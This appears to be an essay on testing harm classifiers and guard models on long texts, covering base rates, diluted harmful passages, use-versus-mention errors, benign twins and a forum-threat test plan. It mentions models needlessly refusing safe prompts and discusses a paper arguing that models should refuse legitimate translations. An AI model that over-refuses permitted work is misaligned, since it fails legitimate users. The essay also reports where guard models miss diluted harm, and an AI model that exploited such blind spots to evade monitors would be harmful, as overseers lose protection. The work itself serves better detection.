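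| Classifier | Harmful responses flagged | Benign responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole responses, reads the whole response | 92% | 7% |
| The same classifier, judges after every token | 98% | 37% |
| Monitor trained on token labels | 97% | 2% |

Using a whole-response classifier on unfinished text raised its false alarm rate fivefold. Token-level training removed those extra false alarms and kept nearly all of the recall.

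The monitor stops a response after counting k harmful tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. An operator can therefore choose a small k for a children's service and a larger one where interruptions would annoy customers.

These results provide little evidence about diluted harm, because about 46% of sentences and a third of words in the dataset's harmful responses are labelled harmful. The token labels are also crude. A language model picked out the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful, including harmless ones.

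A fixed k would also cause more false alarms in long responses. If a monitor wrongly marks one benign token in 1,000, independently of the others, a limit of k = 5 would almost never stop a benign 200-token response, but it would stop 5% of benign 2,000-token responses and 97% of 10,000-token ones. Benign responses in the dataset average only about 220 words, too short to reveal this problem. Counting the tokens marked harmful within a moving window, as the rolling-window probe does with scores, would avoid most of it.

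### When harmful items are rare

When harmful items are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million items, it flags 50 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 5% of its roughly 1,050 flags are correct.

In general, with a prevalence of π, recall H and false alarm rate FA:

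precision = π·H / [π·H + (1 − π)·FA]

| Recall | False alarm rate | Harmful items flagged per million | Benign items flagged per million | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 88% | 0.025% | 88 | 250 | 26% |

Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags to only 9%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 33%. The last row shows the two-stage cascade from the earlier example.

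At this prevalence, the chunking method in LongGuard would find about 30 more harmful items per million than the unmodified guard models, but would wrongly flag about 125,000 more benign ones. That is roughly 4,000 extra false alarms for each extra detection. The same method raised F1 by 17 points on a dataset where most items were harmful.

The same arithmetic applies to much stricter systems. Anthropic's production system flags 0.05% of exchanges. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, four in five flags would still be false alarms.

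How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag blocks a reply, every false alarm affects a user. If it sends an item to a reviewer, chunking shows the reviewer where to look. For 1,000 false alarms on 20,000-word threads, reviewers could start with 256,000 words of flagged pieces instead of all 20 million words, and read further only where a piece needed context.

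## What makes a test of weak harm valid?

A tester who hides a harmful passage in a long text and counts every "safe" verdict as a miss assumes that the passage makes the whole text harmful. This is true when a man threatens a woman in a forum thread about football, because he has still threatened her however many other posts surround his. It may not be true of a history article that contains a slur, where "safe" could be the right verdict.

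### When a passage's label carries over

The simplest rule is that a text gets the warning if it contains the trigger. This rule comes from *Trigger Warnings* (2022), a paper on finding violence in fan fiction. Chen and colleagues apply the same rule in LongGuard, where each long item keeps the label its passage had in the original benchmark.

The rule works when the surrounding text can't change the passage's effect. Instructions for making a weapon are as usable in the middle of a cookery blog as on their own. A policy can also apply the rule without exception to one kind of content. Toloka's *Detecting hidden harm in long contexts*, a data company's account of a dataset it built for a client, describes guidelines under which even the briefest mention of sexual acts involving minors counted as highly severe, whatever the context.

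When the text around harmful words could mean that they are being mentioned rather than used, as in a quotation, people have to judge the item again.

| Passage | Surrounding text | Label of the whole item |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to break someone's arms | Unrelated replies | Harmful |
| The same threat | "He sent me this last night. Should I call the police?" | Judge afresh, probably benign |
| Slur | History article about a propaganda poster | Judge afresh, usually benign |
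| Working instructions for a weapon | Almost anything | Harmful |
| Remark that a back door never locks | Remark that the husband works late | Judge afresh, possibly harmful |

Classifiers often wrongly flag text that mentions harmful content without endorsing it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, paired hateful statements with replies that quote and reject them. Google's Perspective API flagged 20% of the replies for toxicity, and GPT-4 called 9% of them hateful. Across hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 5% of those it had recognised as mentions. These models are old, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found the same error among the tweets that its best trained models scored as most hateful.

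A test that labels a reply "harmful" because of the words it quotes rewards classifiers for making the same mistake. Adding unrelated filler to a harmful passage carries little risk of this mislabelling, because a random encyclopedia extract rarely comments on the text next to it. Filler on the same topic is riskier, because a hateful sentence between two paragraphs on the history of that prejudice can look like a quotation.

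Some passages have doubtful labels even before a tester adds filler. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) repeats a criticism that standard toxicity datasets often lack the context needed for a reliable judgement. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes a dataset of German newspaper comments that records whether the annotators had enough context. A tester could draw passages only from comments where they did, then ask people to judge a sample of those passages again with the filler added.

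### Harmless tasks with harmful content

A prompt can also pair a harmless request with harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, and tested them on nine language models. On average, 51% of translations, 40% of summaries and 35% of explanations were harmful. The rate was only 7% for writing new posts on the text's topic, a task that draws mainly on information the model learned in training.

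Chu and colleagues think the models should have refused, citing a professional code that tells translators to refuse material that could harm the public. That is reasonable for weapon instructions, but a court or a moderation team may need an accurate translation of a hateful post, and their request would look the same as a malicious one.

A test should label the request, the supplied text and the reply separately, and state which of them the classifier has to judge. In one example, a model explained that a text used slurs to demean people of colour, and listed the slurs in partly masked form. The annotators labelled this reply harmless, although the text was harmful.

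Refusals are also a poor measure of detection. On 94 hateful texts, GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time when instructed to check the material first. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by 72 points, to 28%. Both models could evidently recognise much of the material they translated without being told to check.

### Stitched and natural items

LongGuard's items, like Ghorbanpour and Fraser's, combine unrelated texts. Mixing texts at random gives the tester control over each factor and removes differences in topic flow that could affect the results. Ghorbanpour and Fraser regard such tests as a complement to tests on coherent documents.

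The drawback of stitched items is that they have abrupt transitions. A classifier may notice a threat more easily between two paragraphs about river fish than at the end of a long quarrel, or it may treat the threat as noise. Inserting benign passages in the same way, as Chen and colleagues did, at least prevents the classifier from identifying harmful items by their transitions alone. But it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a thread in which anger builds over thirty replies.

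Toloka's dataset is closer to natural writing. Annotators turned source documents of 2,000 to 12,000 characters into 100 long prompts, 80 harmful and 20 harmless but borderline. They also labelled 371 prompts from the client. They highlighted the harmful segments, gave each a category and one of three intensity levels, and recorded whether the harm was implicit or explicit.

Toloka's account is a marketing page that gives no agreement figures or classifier results. The design would also make some comparisons difficult. Seven categories at three levels make 21 combinations, so 80 harmful prompts provide only about four for each. And 64% of the dataset has more than one label, so a classifier could get credit for detecting a threat when it had only detected an insult in the same prompt.

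*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest scholarly equivalent. It uses 4,135 five-sentence passages from fan fiction, some of it book-length. Three people judged whether each passage needed a particular warning, such as one for death or racism. The labels don't record intensity, and agreement was low.

Wiegmann and colleagues found the passages by searching for keywords, because triggering passages are sparse in long stories. Even so, only 23% of the passages they found got a majority vote for a warning. A label on a whole document is therefore weak evidence about any one passage in it, even one that contains a suspicious word. They acknowledge that the search also makes the dataset weak on implied harm, because it could not select passages without a listed word.

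Measuring a detection limit requires stitched items, because nobody can find the same threat in real threads of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words. A practical compromise is to write the threat into a real thread, with names that match and a plausible reason for the quarrel, and to keep a smaller set of untouched threads as a check.

### Controls

A recall figure for diluted passages could reflect several things besides the detection of harm. Other versions of the same item can separate them.

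| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Passage alone | Whether the classifier recognises the passage at all |
| Passage in filler | Recall under dilution |
| Benign twin in the same filler | False alarms from topic and vocabulary |
| Filler alone, at the same length | False alarms from the filler |
| Harmful text throughout, at the same length | The effect of length without dilution |

A benign twin is a harmless text that shares a topic and many words with a harmful one. For example, the benign twin of "I'll come round on Friday and break your arms" could be "I'll come round on Friday to see how you're managing with two broken arms".

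Harmless twins, which contain the same words as the harmful messages, help show whether a classifier is reacting only to those words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the automated moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch. On some datasets, it let through up to 94% of hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod removed all of them. A test made up of hateful messages with slurs would have given it perfect recall, and only harmless messages containing the same words would have exposed its reliance on slurs.

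*Membrane* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, describes XSTest (2024) as an early benchmark of this kind for refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a newer set of paired prompts, TwinPrompt (2025), to measure both refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of safe ones.

Good harmless twins are hard to write. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 generated. The researchers ruled out harmless prompts that announce their good purpose, such as a request for security measures to prevent an attack, because models almost never refuse them. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts when the wording was ambiguous, educational or story-like. Some of those prompts are borderline, though, so people should check that each twin is benign. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has a cleaner method for political prompts, which keeps the named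 event or institution and changes the request from explaining it to arguing for a side.

These benchmarks consist of prompts without filler. In a dilution test, the harmful passage and its harmless twin should appear at the same point in the same filler.

Suppose a classifier flags 210 of 300 threads when they contain a threat, 90 when a harmless twin replaces the threat, and 30 when they contain neither. Suppose also that those 30 are flagged in all three versions. The apparent recall is 70%. Of the 270 threads the classifier passes with nothing inserted, it flags 180 (67%) when the threat is added and 60 (22%) when the twin is added. The classifier does respond to the threat, but it would also flag more than a fifth of these threads for a harmless remark about broken arms.

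The last control is the hardest to build. LongGuard fills the whole length with copies of one passage, but in Chu and colleagues' experiments, some models reacted to repeated text with confusion and asked the user to stop repeating it. Several models also produced fewer harmful translations when the input contained different harmful texts than when it contained copies of one. With five texts, the difference for GPT-4 Turbo was 30 points. These experiments tested models doing a task, not guard models giving verdicts, but the results suggest that it would be better to fill the length with different passages of the same kind.

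### When the classifier helps to build its own test

Screening filler with the guard models under test, as Chen and colleagues may have done, can distort the models' ranking as well as lower their measured false alarm rates. Suppose classifiers A and B each wrongly flag 2% of harmless extracts, and a tester discards everything that A flags. A then flags none of the remaining extracts, while B might still flag 1.5%. If each benign test item combines 100 of these extracts, and a classifier judges each extract separately and flags the item if it flags any of them, A has no false alarms and B flags about 78% of the items, assuming independent errors.

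Using only outside classifiers for screening reduces the problem, but different classifiers often make the same mistakes. A better method is to have people read the extracts that the screening models flag, perhaps 2,000 out of 100,000, and put the harmless ones back. The filler then keeps the murder reports and angry jokes that cause false alarms in practice.

People should also read a random sample of the extracts that no model flagged. If they find no harm in 300 of them, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the unflagged extracts are harmful. A 1% rate is still too high for long items, because about 63% of items with 100 extracts would contain at least one harmful extract. For the final test set, people may have to read all the filler.

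Chu and colleagues tested four classifiers as screens for a translating model. They placed each of 94 hateful texts among three news texts of 250 to 350 words. They checked the news texts by hand but used the same three every time, so an oddity in one could have affected every result.

The choice of harmful texts was also circular, because the team selected them with one of the four classifiers it was testing. An uncensored model wrote 2,500 candidates, and the team kept only the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged, so the test excluded any harmful text that the service did not flag. With filler added, the service missed about 5% of the texts, while Llama Guard 3 missed at least 79%. The selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Llama Guard 3 missed none of the texts without filler.

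*Localizing Safety Alignment* goes further and keeps only prompts that a safety-trained model refuses but the same model without safety training answers. This suits a study of where refusals arise inside a model, but the safety-trained model's recall on those prompts would be 100%, because they were selected for its refusals.

Automatic grading can fail for the same reason as the classifiers being tested. When Chu and colleagues changed the length, share or position of the harmful text, the replies changed too and the automatic labels became unreliable, so two people labelled those replies instead.

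### Scoring the item or the marked passage

LongGuard counts a correct verdict on a whole item as a success whatever caused it, while Ghorbanpour and Fraser's list task counts a flag in the wrong place as an error.

Suppose 100 threads each contain one threat. A classifier splits each thread into pieces and flags at least one piece in 70 threads, but a flagged piece contains the threat in only 45 of them. Recall is 70% when measured by thread and 45% when measured by the passage containing the threat. The other 25 threads count as detections only because the classifier raised a false alarm elsewhere in the thread.

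Span scoring, which compares the flagged text with the marked passage, needs two numbers:

coverage = marked words flagged / all marked words

span precision = marked words flagged / all words flagged

If a 2,000-word thread contains a 40-word threat, flagging a 256-word piece that includes the whole threat gives a coverage of 100% (the share of the threat that is flagged) and a span precision of 16% (the share of the flagged text that is the threat). Flagging the whole thread gives the same coverage but a span precision of 2%, so reporting coverage alone would favour a classifier that flags everything. Since annotators disagree about where a passage begins and ends, a tester could count a coverage of at least half as a detection.

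Many guard models return only a verdict, without showing which part of the item triggered it. The tester can still replace the harmful passage with harmless text of the same length and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict is still "unsafe", something else in the item was enough to trigger it.

Span scores don't suit every kind of harm. The remarks about the husband and the back door are threatening together, so annotators would have to mark both as one passage. The same marked words can also appear in both a harmful item and a benign one. In Gligorić and colleagues' 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Annotators should therefore judge the item as well as mark the words.

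Scoring the final outcome measures the whole system, not just the classifier. Chu and colleagues counted harmful translations that got past both the classifier and the translating model. With Llama Guard 2 as the classifier and filler around the texts, the rate was 10% when Gemma translated and 98% when Qwen3 did. The classifier and inputs were the same, so the difference comes from the translating models. Llama Guard 2 therefore missed at least 98% of the texts, which could not be inferred from the Gemma result alone.

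### A test plan for threats in forum threads

The following plan would measure how well a classifier finds threats of serious injury in long forum threads. The suggested numbers are for a team that has a few weeks for writing and labelling.

Writers invent 300 situations, each paired with its own real thread of at least 16,000 words. For each situation, they write the same threat in an open and an implied form, each at about 40 and about 160 words, and a benign counterpart to each of these four versions. The tester cuts every thread to three lengths and inserts the passages near the start of 100 threads, near the middle of another 100 and near the end of the remaining 100.

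| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Length of thread | 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words |
| Length of threat | 40 and 160 words |
| Explicitness | Open and implied |
| Position | Start, middle and end |

The first three factors make 12 combinations. Some have the same share of harmful words but different amounts, such as 40 words in 4,000 and 160 in 16,000, which helps separate the effects of share and amount. Severity stays constant in the main test. A smaller test at 4,000 words uses 300 open threats of minor damage, such as letting down someone's tyres, so that a change in severity isn't confused with a change in explicitness.

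| Set | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Threats in threads (300 × 4 versions × 3 lengths) | 3,600 |
| Twins in the same places | 3,600 |
| The same threads with neither | 900 |
| Threats and twins alone | 2,400 |
| Items made entirely of different threats, 300 per length | 900 |
| Minor threats and their twins | 600 |
| Untouched natural threads, half containing threats | 400 |
| Other ordinary threads, for setting thresholds (600 × 3 lengths) | 1,800 |
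| Total | 14,200 |

Three people who don't know which version is which judge every threat and twin, first by itself and then with the replies around it. The tester drops a situation if the majority label changes or is wrong for any version, and reports how many were dropped. Reading the 300 full threads would take one person about 320 hours at 250 words a minute. If that takes too long, people can read the extracts that several outside classifiers flag, plus a large random sample of the rest.

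Before looking at any results on threats, the tester sets a threshold at each length so that the classifier flags 5% of the 600 ordinary threads. The 300 threads with neither a threat nor a twin provide a separate check of the false alarm rate, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the classifier gives only verdicts, the tester can't set a threshold and simply reports its false alarm rate.

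With 300 threats in each combination, the margin of error on recall is about 6 percentage points when recall is near 50%. Each single position has only 100 threats, so its margin is about 10 points. Confirming a recall above 95% takes about 600 threats per combination, so the tester should estimate that limit from a curve fitted across lengths. All versions of a situation share a thread, so the analysis has to treat them as related.

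The tester should report:

- recall for each of the 12 combinations, next to the false alarm rates on ordinary threads and on twins
- recall on the threats alone, and how often removing a threat from a flagged thread changes the verdict to "safe"
- coverage and span precision, if the classifier gives locations
- unreadable outputs, counted separately from "safe" verdicts
- the smallest threat detected at each length with a stated recall, or a statement that no tested size reached it

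Finally, the tester compares recall on the natural threads with the fitted curve's prediction for threads of similar length that contain threats of similar size and explicitness. With 200 natural threats, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a gap of 20 points would mean that the inserted threats are easier or harder to find than real ones. In that case, the detection limits shouldn't be applied to a live forum without correction.
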